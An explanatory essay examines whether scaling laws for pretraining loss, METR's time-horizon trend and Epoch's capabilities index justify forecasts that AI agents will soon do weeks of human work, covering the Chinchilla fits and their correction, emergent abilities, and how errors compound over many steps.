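# Do scaling laws and benchmark trends justify forecasts of rapid gains in AI agents?

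## The forecast and the steps of inference behind it

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a terminal for executing code, so it can take many actions towards a goal without human input at each step. Since 2025, several researchers and companies have forecast that agents will soon complete work that takes a skilled person weeks or months. Most of these forecasts extrapolate from a measure of AI capability that has changed in an orderly way, by fitting a curve to it and extending the curve past the last measurement.

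The curves describe three quantities. Loss, a model's average error in predicting text, falls as developers use more computation for training. The time horizon, which the evaluation group METR introduced in March 2025, is the length of task that a model is expected to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many tests into one score.

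### What the forecasters predict

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a typical version of the forecast in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic wrote that the length of task models can "reliably" complete on their own had been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 managed software tasks of about four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks of 12 hours. If the trend held, tasks of several days could come into range during 2026, and "in 2027, AI systems could be capable of tasks that take a person weeks".

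"Reliably" is too strong a word here, because the 12 hours are a 50% horizon, the task length at which METR expects the model to fail as often as it succeeds. The horizon is much shorter under a stricter standard. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a model of early 2026, at 16 hours or more. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam reads about 4 hours for the same model from the 80% version of METR's chart.

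Some forecasters go well beyond weeks of work. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. They mean, roughly, that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. He and his colleagues revised their forecasts because METR estimated on 5 November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

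Lifland and Kokotajlo work at the AI Futures Project, which builds forecasting models and wrote the *AI 2027* scenario of a rapid takeoff. Much of their data comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that takes no money from the AI companies but depends on their cooperation for access, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes. Epoch AI maintains the ECI and the benchmark data behind it. The laboratories, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the models and decide how much outsiders learn about how the models are used in-house. Anthropic, for example, redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its November conclusions. The critics include Naam, who argues that the benchmark curves greatly overstate what agents accomplish in real research, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who objected in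 *The latest AI scaling graph*, soon after METR's first chart appeared, that an intriguing graph need not mean very much.

### Straight lines, doubling times and S-curves

METR draws its chart on a logarithmic scale. On an ordinary axis, equal distances add equal amounts: one hour, two hours, three hours. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances multiply by equal amounts: one minute, ten minutes, a hundred minutes. A horizon that starts at $H_0$ and doubles every $d$ months has, after $t$ months, the length

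$$H(t) = H_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}$$

Taking logarithms of both sides gives $\log_2 H(t) = \log_2 H_0 + t/d$, a straight line with slope $1/d$. A straight line on a logarithmic chart therefore means exponential growth, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. If the line curves upwards, growth is faster than exponential, or superexponential. The ECI differs because its scale is already roughly logarithmic. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon.

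A quantity that doubles every $d$ months grows by a factor of $2^{12/d}$ in a year. That factor is about 3.3 for a doubling time of seven months and 8 for four months. Anthropic's three examples only partly fit the four-month doubling time. The horizon rose eightfold in the year from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4.6, which matches it, but rose more than twentyfold from Opus 3 to Sonnet 3.7. Three models from one company are a small sample, and not all of them led the field when they came out.

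The same formula turns a doubling time into dates. The table starts from the 12 hours METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, and uses a 40-hour working week.

| 50% time horizon | Date if it doubles every 4 months | Date if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (one week) | September 2026 | February 2027 |
| 80 hours (two weeks) | January 2027 | September 2027 |
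| 160 hours (four weeks) | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| 2,000 hours (one year) | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |

Either rate yields "weeks" at some point in 2027, so Anthropic's forecast does not depend on the recent acceleration, although forecasts of months or years of work do. The starting point is also uncertain. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. At a four-month doubling time, starting from the low end would make every date in the table about five months later, and starting from the high end would make every date about ten months earlier.

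Few things grow exponentially for ever, and the usual alternative is the logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched S. It climbs slowly, then steeply, then flattens towards a ceiling $L$:

$$H(t) = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}}$$

Here $t_0$ is the midpoint, where the curve reaches half its ceiling, and $k$ sets how steep it is. Long before the midpoint, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so the formula reduces to roughly $L e^{-k t_0} \cdot e^{kt}$, an ordinary exponential. Measurements from that period determine the product $L e^{-k t_0}$ but not $L$ itself. A ceiling a hundred times higher fits them just as well if the midpoint is late enough to keep the product the same.

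METR does not fit a logistic curve to the growth of the horizon. Its staff have seen no sign of slowing, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that small differences in early data would produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling. This sensitivity is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling, but it isn't evidence that no ceiling exists. The lack of slowing rules out a limit just above the latest measurements, but any higher limit remains possible. Anthropic acknowledges that its exponential trends "may actually turn out to be S-curves", though it thinks a stall is unlikely and says it has not yet seen the trends slow.

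### From computing power to useful agents

A forecast that goes from computing power to useful agents depends on six inferences: that more compute lowers loss, that lower loss raises success on tasks, that success follows a regular upward trend over time, that the trend will continue, that success on benchmarks carries over to real work, and that doing real work well makes agents useful.

In pretraining, one stage of a model's training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. Its loss falls along a predictable curve as the developer adds computation, or compute, and researchers call a formula fitted to that curve a scaling law. Laboratories still track loss closely. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #196* that in November 2026 OpenAI published a record of how its pretraining perplexity, a direct transformation of loss, had improved over time, and proposed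 it as a measure for pacing development.

To get from lower loss to more capable agents, a forecaster has to assume that a model that predicts text better will also fix more bugs or run more experiments correctly. The link is loose, partly because reinforcement learning and inference compute also raise success without lowering pretraining loss. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which developers reward the model for outcomes, such as code that passes its tests. Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses when it runs, for example on long reasoning or repeated attempts. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl observed in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that scores on hard mathematics and science questions improved in 2025 largely without larger training runs. A forecaster who tracked only the size of training runs would have missed these gains.

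Showing that success rises regularly with time requires a measure that lasts, and benchmarks usually don't. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. Its score cannot pass 100%, so its curve eventually flattens even if models keep improving, and researchers then call it saturated. According to Anthropic, scores on SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source software, went from low single digits to saturation in two years. A harder test then replaces the old one, but its scores are not comparable, which, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, makes it impossible to draw a long trend line. METR avoided this problem by placing easy and hard tasks on one scale of human working time, and Epoch AI by statistically estimating a common score from many benchmarks. Neither scale has a built-in maximum,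 but sufficiently hard tasks can run out, and by May 2026 METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Many forecasts about agents start from this point. They plot the horizon against each model's release date and leave out compute and loss. This avoids two doubtful inferences. But models improved because companies bought more chips, gathered more data and hired more researchers, so extending the line into 2027 assumes that these inputs will keep growing or that something else will take their place. The AI Futures Project makes part of this assumption explicit by tying its milestones to "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware.

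Even if the trend continues, it supports a forecast about real work only if success on benchmark tasks carries over to the workplace. METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, and a program can score most of them. Lee notes that tasks in an ordinary workplace depend on other tasks and other people, that goals shift along the way, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is any good. METR denies that an eight-hour horizon would mean that AI can automate all jobs, and it compares its human times to those of a new hire or a contractor who does not know the project. The difference shows up in company data. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in October 2026 agents at the company completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Several months earlier, METR had measured 50% horizons of 12 hours and more on its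 own tasks.

The usefulness of an agent that succeeds at real work half the time depends on who checks its output. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls a 50% success rate "genuinely transformative" in research where a person reviews the output and keeps only the successes. The same rate is a disaster when the output goes straight to a customer, and the newsletter puts the threshold for autonomous commercial use somewhere between 95% and 99.9%. Usefulness can therefore stay flat while the success rate climbs, then rise quickly once the rate passes the level a particular use requires.

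### Three claims about one curve

People who speak of "the trend" often treat three claims as one: that past curves were smooth, that the indices will keep rising at their recent rate, and that this rise indicates what agents will be able to do for people. A person can accept any one of these claims and doubt the others, and each needs its own kind of support.

Past curves have been smooth, but to justify relying on the trend, one also has to show that it survives reasonable changes in the tasks and the statistics. The doubling time of METR's time horizons holds up fairly well. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, the long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, though the new fit reused the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, allowed for errors in the human completion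 times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The length of tasks AI systems complete can grow smoothly even if their ability improves unevenly. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how much harder tasks become for AI as they take humans longer, and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The horizon was about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and about 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, so some of that growth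 may be due more to measuring progress in human time than to improvement in the models.

To justify forecasting that the indices will keep rising at their recent rate, a forecaster needs reasons to think that the causes of the rise will persist. The forecaster also needs to know the recent rate, which is disputed. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found Anthropic's own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. OpenAI found only a small increase on a similar measure of its own models. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* concedes that public models alone could support a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno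 a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, part of the apparent acceleration is a return to normal.

Anthropic avoids this burden by writing "if this trend holds." A conditional forecast needs only correct arithmetic, which readers can check using the table above. Someone planning for 2027 also needs to know how likely the trend is to hold, which cannot be calculated from the curve.

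The claim about what agents will do for people needs evidence from outside the benchmarks, however long or smooth the curve. Second Thoughts recalls that by 2018 language models were beating humans on a test of reading comprehension but were still useless for most tasks. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), readers have taken METR's chart as proof that general AI is close, evidence of approaching catastrophe and a reason to reorganise companies, though it measures none of these. Naam grants that the charts may be "narrowly correct" about a benchmark but rejects them as a guide to real work. Anthropic also separates practical effects from gains in capability. It would expect major changes as people put existing models to use, even if models stopped improving today.

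The forecasters themselves have doubts about this last inference. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead called METR's trend the best single piece of evidence for predicting when AI will automate coding, despite its flaws (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). By August they were looking for other methods, because they could not say how long a time horizon an AI would need for a company to keep it over its human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

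## How training compute predicts a model's loss

The step from compute to loss has better experimental support than any other in the forecast, because researchers can train models of many sizes and measure the result. During pretraining a model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

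$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the test text and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token at position $i$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in seven would have a loss of $\ln 7$, about 1.95 nats per token. The loss would be zero if the model gave every correct token a probability of 1.

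### Fitting a curve to small models

To make a scaling law, researchers train a series of fairly small models that differ in size and amount of training text, and record the final loss of each. They choose a formula with a few free constants and search for the values that bring its predictions closest to the measured losses. They then use the formula to predict a larger model's final loss from its size and amount of training text before anyone trains it. The prediction can be checked by training that model.

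Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did this with networks of 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and with 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. They found a separate power law for each resource, which holds when the other resources are plentiful:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076} \qquad L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{0.095} \qquad L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

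$N$ is the number of parameters, excluding those that only encode the vocabulary. $D$ is the number of training tokens. $C$ is the training compute when the developer picks the best model size for the budget and trains in small batches. The fitted constants $N_c$ ($8.8 \times 10^{13}$ parameters), $D_c$ ($5.4 \times 10^{13}$ tokens) and $C_c$ ($3.1 \times 10^{8}$ petaflop/s-days, each $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ arithmetic operations) depend on how the researchers split text into tokens and have no deeper meaning. The exponents matter more because they determine the rate of improvement. On a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, each law is a straight line whose downward slope equals its exponent.

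The slopes are shallow. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or 0.95. Ten times the compute multiplies it by $10^{-0.05}$, or 0.89. Halving the loss would take about a million ($2^{20}$) times the compute. Later work mostly agrees on the compute exponent. According to a survey in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), nearly all studies that fit a pure power law get about 0.05.

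A pure power law for loss can't hold forever, because it falls towards zero and text can't be predicted perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening in their data, but they estimated where it must begin. They used most of any extra compute for larger models and little for more text, so the loss predicted from compute would eventually fall below the loss predicted from the amount of text. The two predictions crossed at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days and 1.7 nats per token, and they conjectured that this loss might be roughly the unpredictability of language itself. They warned that these figures could be off by a factor of ten either way.

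### The Chinchilla formula and its floor

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the floor into the formula. They trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

with $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. $N$ and $D$ are again parameters and training tokens. The term $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the loss a model suffers because it has a limited number of parameters, and $B/D^{\beta}$ is the loss from training on a limited amount of text. Both shrink towards zero as a developer adds compute.

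$E$ is the irreducible loss, the average uncertainty that would remain for an ideal predictor with unlimited data, so it does not shrink with scale. For example, many words could follow "She was born in", and if the earlier text doesn't settle which one is right, a bigger model can only estimate the probability of each more accurately.

The formula also shows how to divide a compute budget between model size and training text. Training takes about $C = 6ND$ operations, so for a fixed $C$, a larger model must train on less text. Substituting $D = C/6N$ and minimising the loss over $N$ gives a best model size proportional to $C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$. The best number of tokens per parameter is then proportional to $C^{(\alpha-\beta)/(\alpha+\beta)}$, as derived in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025). If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nearly equal, that ratio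 hardly changes with compute, and the developer should increase model size and training text at about the same rate.

For ten times the compute, Kaplan's team had recommended a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much text, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by about 3.2 times. They traced part of the difference to the learning-rate schedule, which makes training steps smaller towards the end of a run. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule length for every run, which made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length. To test the new advice, the DeepMind team trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of compute as the company's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

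The rule accounts only for the compute used in training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers often train a small model on far more text than the rule recommends, because a small model takes less compute to run.

### What ten times the compute buys

The example starts with Chinchilla. With the published constants, the parameter term $406.4/(7 \times 10^{10})^{0.34}$ is about 0.083 and the token term $410.7/(1.4 \times 10^{12})^{0.28}$ is about 0.163. Adding the floor of 1.69 gives a predicted loss of 1.94. Each further row of the table multiplies compute by ten, with parameters and tokens each growing by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$.

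| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from model size | Loss from limited data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 10 times | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.86 |
| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| 1,000 times | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 0.026 | 0.062 | 1.78 |

The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.07 nats, a little under 4%. The second lowers it by 0.05 and the third by less than 0.04. The part of the loss that training can remove falls from 0.247 to 0.175 in the first step, a cut of 29%, and later steps cut what remains of it by nearly the same proportion. The same curve can therefore show shrinking or nearly steady returns to compute, depending on whether one subtracts the loss that training cannot remove.

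Subtracting a floor (an estimated minimum) from the loss changes the fitted exponent. In one comparison in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, a pure power law gave an exponent of 0.067 and explained 96% of the variation, while a power law with a floor gave 0.120 and explained 99.99%. Two such curves can be close over the measured range but diverge beyond it.

### The replication and the corrected constants

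The published constants were slightly wrong. In the Epoch AI study *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 245 of the original data points from a chart in the DeepMind paper, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. They excluded five outliers, models trained on very little text for their size, and fitted the same formula to the rest. Their constants are $E = 1.82$, $A = 482$, $B = 2{,}085$, $\alpha = 0.348$ and $\beta = 0.366$.

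This curve fitted the points much better, for two reasons. The DeepMind paper had rounded $\beta$ to 0.28 from the 0.2849 in its source file, which overstates the data term by about 13% for a typical training set. The optimisation program had also stopped before it reached the best fit, because Hoffmann's team had averaged the errors over the models instead of adding them up. The team confirmed this. The early stop also explained why the original error bars were so narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have required some 600,000 training runs.

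The correction doesn't change the paper's practical advice. The published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which conflicted with the 20 that DeepMind used for Chinchilla and with the results of the paper's two other estimation methods. The corrected constants imply about 20, and they still support increasing model size and data at equal rates. But the corrected fit is less precise than the published one appeared to be. For training runs of $10^{26}$ operations or more, it is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

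The correction also raises the estimated floor, the loss that no amount of compute can get below, from 1.69 to 1.82, even though both sets of constants describe the same experiments. This change matters more to a forecaster because it is more than twice the gain that the corrected constants predict from ten times Chinchilla's compute, a drop in loss from 1.97 to 1.92. For a hundred times Chinchilla's compute, the published constants predict a loss of 1.81, which is roughly the corrected floor.

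The floor also depends on the text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to DeepMind's results on C4, another collection of web pages, and got a floor of about 1.87. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) defines the irreducible loss as the lowest loss a model could reach on the test text after unlimited training on the training text. Some of that loss may come from a mismatch between the two texts, which better training data could remove. Measurements can only give an upper limit on the true floor, since it can't be higher than the best loss anyone has achieved. For a sample of recent text, *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses the loss of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, 0.334 nats per byte, as that limit.

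### The GPT-4 prediction

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes using a scaling law to predict a very large model's final loss, since tuning such a model by trial and error is too expensive. OpenAI's researchers trained smaller models by the same method, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They fitted $L(C) = aC^{b} + c$ to the smaller models' losses, where $C$ is training compute, $b$ is negative and $c$ is the irreducible loss. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any results from it, they used the curve to predict GPT-4's final loss on company code that was not in the training data, and the prediction closely matched the result.

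OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss over four orders of magnitude of compute before the result was known, which is much stronger evidence than a curve fitted to known results. It also used small models to predict GPT-4's success on some coding problems, but that is a separate inference because it concerns tasks rather than loss. OpenAI showed the match between predicted and actual loss on a chart without stating the size of the error. Outsiders can't repeat the exercise because the company kept the model's size, compute, data and training method secret.

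Published formulas have been less accurate when used to predict the loss of models trained with much more compute. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to only the runs in DeepMind's data that used less compute, then used it to predict the rest. The formula describes the full data set well, but its predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. Hoffmann and colleagues had noticed something similar when they fitted straight lines to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their best runs and got different slopes. OpenAI's predictions probably succeeded in large part because it worked to make training behave the same way at every scale.

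### OpenAI's perplexity record

The perplexity record that OpenAI published in November 2026 begins with GPT-3.5. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presents it in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

A model's perplexity is the number of equally likely options that would leave a guesser as uncertain as the model. A model that gives each correct token a probability of one in seven has a perplexity of 7, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss.

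The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's code that the company kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A recent model that began to solve open mathematical problems had a loss of about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If the loss uses the natural logarithm, as is usual, perplexity fell from 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the recent model. OpenAI's losses are not comparable with Chinchilla's 1.94, which comes from different text split into different tokens.

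The decline was uneven. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reads the chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and then a steep fall starting with GPT-5.3. OpenAI attributes the acceleration in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and in smaller part to automation by AI. Tracking loss alone would have missed much of the progress in the nearly flat years, when OpenAI's models improved a great deal. METR's time horizon, for example, rose about tenfold just between GPT-4 and o1. thezvi concludes that until late 2025 the company's progress came almost entirely from post-training and from having models reason at length before answering.

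Part of the standstill may be a measurement artefact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi relays a concern that the chart does not correct for this. A tokenizer that makes fewer, longer tokens raises the loss per token even if the model predicts the text equally well, so an uncorrected change could hide an improvement. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the whole curve comes from the measurement, which thezvi thinks is possible but unlikely. Microsoft has since tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same code with the same tokenizer and reported a result of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. This allows a direct comparison between the two companies' models, but it does not show whether the older points are accurate.

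OpenAI doesn't know the floor for its own test text either, so it can't tell how much of the removable loss its recent progress has removed. The loss fell by 0.15, or 16%, from GPT-4 to the 0.76 model. That is about a quarter of the loss that training could still remove after GPT-4 if the floor is 0.3, and about half if the floor is 0.6. Pachocki expects smaller drops in perplexity to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor, and Kaplan and colleagues suggested in 2020 that the distance to the floor might be the more meaningful measure. Neither gives a way to convert that distance into ability.

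### What the law holds fixed

A scaling law's constants apply to one architecture, one mixture of data and one training method, and changing any of these can shift the curve. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), for example, studied models that generate text by gradually refining a whole passage instead of adding one token at a time. Their loss fell with scale at a similar rate to that of token-by-token models, but the best use of a given amount of compute required 2.2 to 6.7 times as much training text as the Chinchilla rule prescribes, with a correspondingly smaller model. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by the Chinese company DeepSeek in which better text called for fewer tokens per parameter.

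Researchers have no settled explanation of why loss follows a power law, as *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) points out. When engineers know the mechanism behind a physical law, they can predict the conditions under which it will fail. Without a settled explanation for scaling laws, researchers can rely only on the range they have tested, and the frontier models of interest usually lie outside it.

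The formulas predict loss from parameters, tokens and compute, but they don't include time. To predict the loss a model will reach in 2027, a forecaster must also estimate how much compute developers will use then and how much they will have improved their methods. OpenAI's record includes dates, but it doesn't separate the effect of more compute from the effect of better methods.

The formulas predict the average loss over every token in the test text, not performance on any particular skill. Most of those tokens have little to do with whether a program works or a proof is valid. A drop of 0.07 nats could come from slightly better guesses everywhere or from a large improvement on a few difficult passages. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would bring better performance on useful tasks, and warned that its smooth decline "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability".

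## From loss to success on a task

A slightly better guess at a token lowers the loss slightly, but most tests of ability count only whether the finished answer is right. A model can get steadily better at predicting the tokens of a correct answer long before it produces a whole one. Until then, its test score stays near zero, and forecasters have no trend in the score to extrapolate.

### Emergent abilities

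Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' scores. They collected dozens of examples from models of the GPT-3 generation. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored near zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumped at $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations. Google's LaMDA models jumped similarly at $10^{23}$. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about $10^{22}$ operations did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did far better.

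One of their cases shows that a flat score can mislead. The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models, trained with up to about $5 \times 10^{23}$ operations, did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning. GPT-3's developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM then scored above chance with about five times as much compute and no major change in design.

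Wei and colleagues thought that the amount of compute needed for an ability could change. They expected that better training data, for example, could make the same ability appear in a smaller model.

### The scoring explanation

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model's loss on the tokens of the correct answer is $\ell$. It then gets each token right with probability $e^{-\ell}$. If the answer has $n$ tokens, every token must be right, and errors are independent, then

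$$\text{accuracy} \approx \left(e^{-\ell}\right)^{n} = e^{-n\ell}$$

The expected number of wrong tokens is about $n(1 - e^{-\ell})$, which changes much more gradually. The table shows the results of both formulas for a ten-token answer, with the loss halved in each successive row.

| Loss per answer token | Chance that one token is right | Expected wrong tokens out of ten | Chance that all ten are right |
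|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 45% | 5.5 | 0.03% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 3.3 | 1.8% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 1.8 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 0.5 | 61% |

On a test of 100 questions, the model in the top row would almost certainly get none right, and the next model would get about two. To a researcher who tested only these two and the model in the bottom row, the ability would seem to appear suddenly.

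Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models doing two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted the tokens that would have to change to correct each answer, the models improved smoothly with size. When they kept all-or-nothing scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, the collection of tests that had supplied many of the original examples, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exactly matching answer, and the other only for ranking the right option first. The researchers also created jumps on purpose in a series of small image-compression networks. The networks' errors fell smoothly with size, but the number of images with an error below a chosen cutoff rose suddenly.

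Wei and colleagues had already noticed part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, small models' loss on the correct answers was falling while their scores had barely changed. They still considered this an incomplete explanation for the jumps in scores, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the model only has to pick an option, and because they could not predict from the loss at what scale the score would rise.

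*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) found that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict from loss because they also depend on the probability that models give to wrong options. Suppose a model raises its probability for the right answer from 30% to 36%, so its loss on that answer falls. If it also raises its probability for one wrong option from 28% to 40%, its answer changes from right to wrong. To predict the score, a forecaster has to predict how the model divides its probability among all the options.

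Some jumps in performance remain when the scoring changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training on MMLU and a similar exam, C-Eval. It measured accuracy, the probability of the correct option, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the model's probabilities. All three began to improve markedly only after pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even though the last two are continuous. A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that scoring explains some reported cases but not all. Researchers have since seen sharp transitions in the loss on single examples and in models' internal representations within one training run. Schaeffer and colleagues had said they were not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

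### When users need the whole answer

A smooth measure may be of little help to someone who needs the task done. A program with one wrong token may not run at all, even if the other 499 are right. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) responds to the scoring explanation by arguing that people often care about the all-or-nothing result, and that it is unclear whether anyone can predict that result from the smooth measure. It also suggests that researchers may find the right smooth measure only after seeing the jump.

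The two positions are compatible, because a model can change gradually while what people can use it for changes abruptly. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that human preferences may have thresholds. In the table above, the smooth measure gives advance warning, since someone who knew the loss in the first two rows and how fast it was falling could calculate the last row. But this requires the loss on the correct answer, not the loss on general text. Unlike an arithmetic problem, which has one correct answer, a software project has a great many acceptable solutions, so nobody can list the tokens on which to measure the loss.

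### How errors compound over many steps

Agents face the same multiplication with steps in place of tokens. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use it to argue that small gains in accuracy can have large effects. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and no mistake can be repaired, a task of $t$ steps succeeds with probability $p^t$. Setting this equal to a required success rate $s$ and solving for the number of steps gives

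$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Success rate per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising per-step accuracy $p$ from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, but it makes the task length at which a model succeeds half the time about ten times as long. When errors are rare, $\ln p$ is close to minus the error rate, so this length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, and halving the error rate roughly doubles it.

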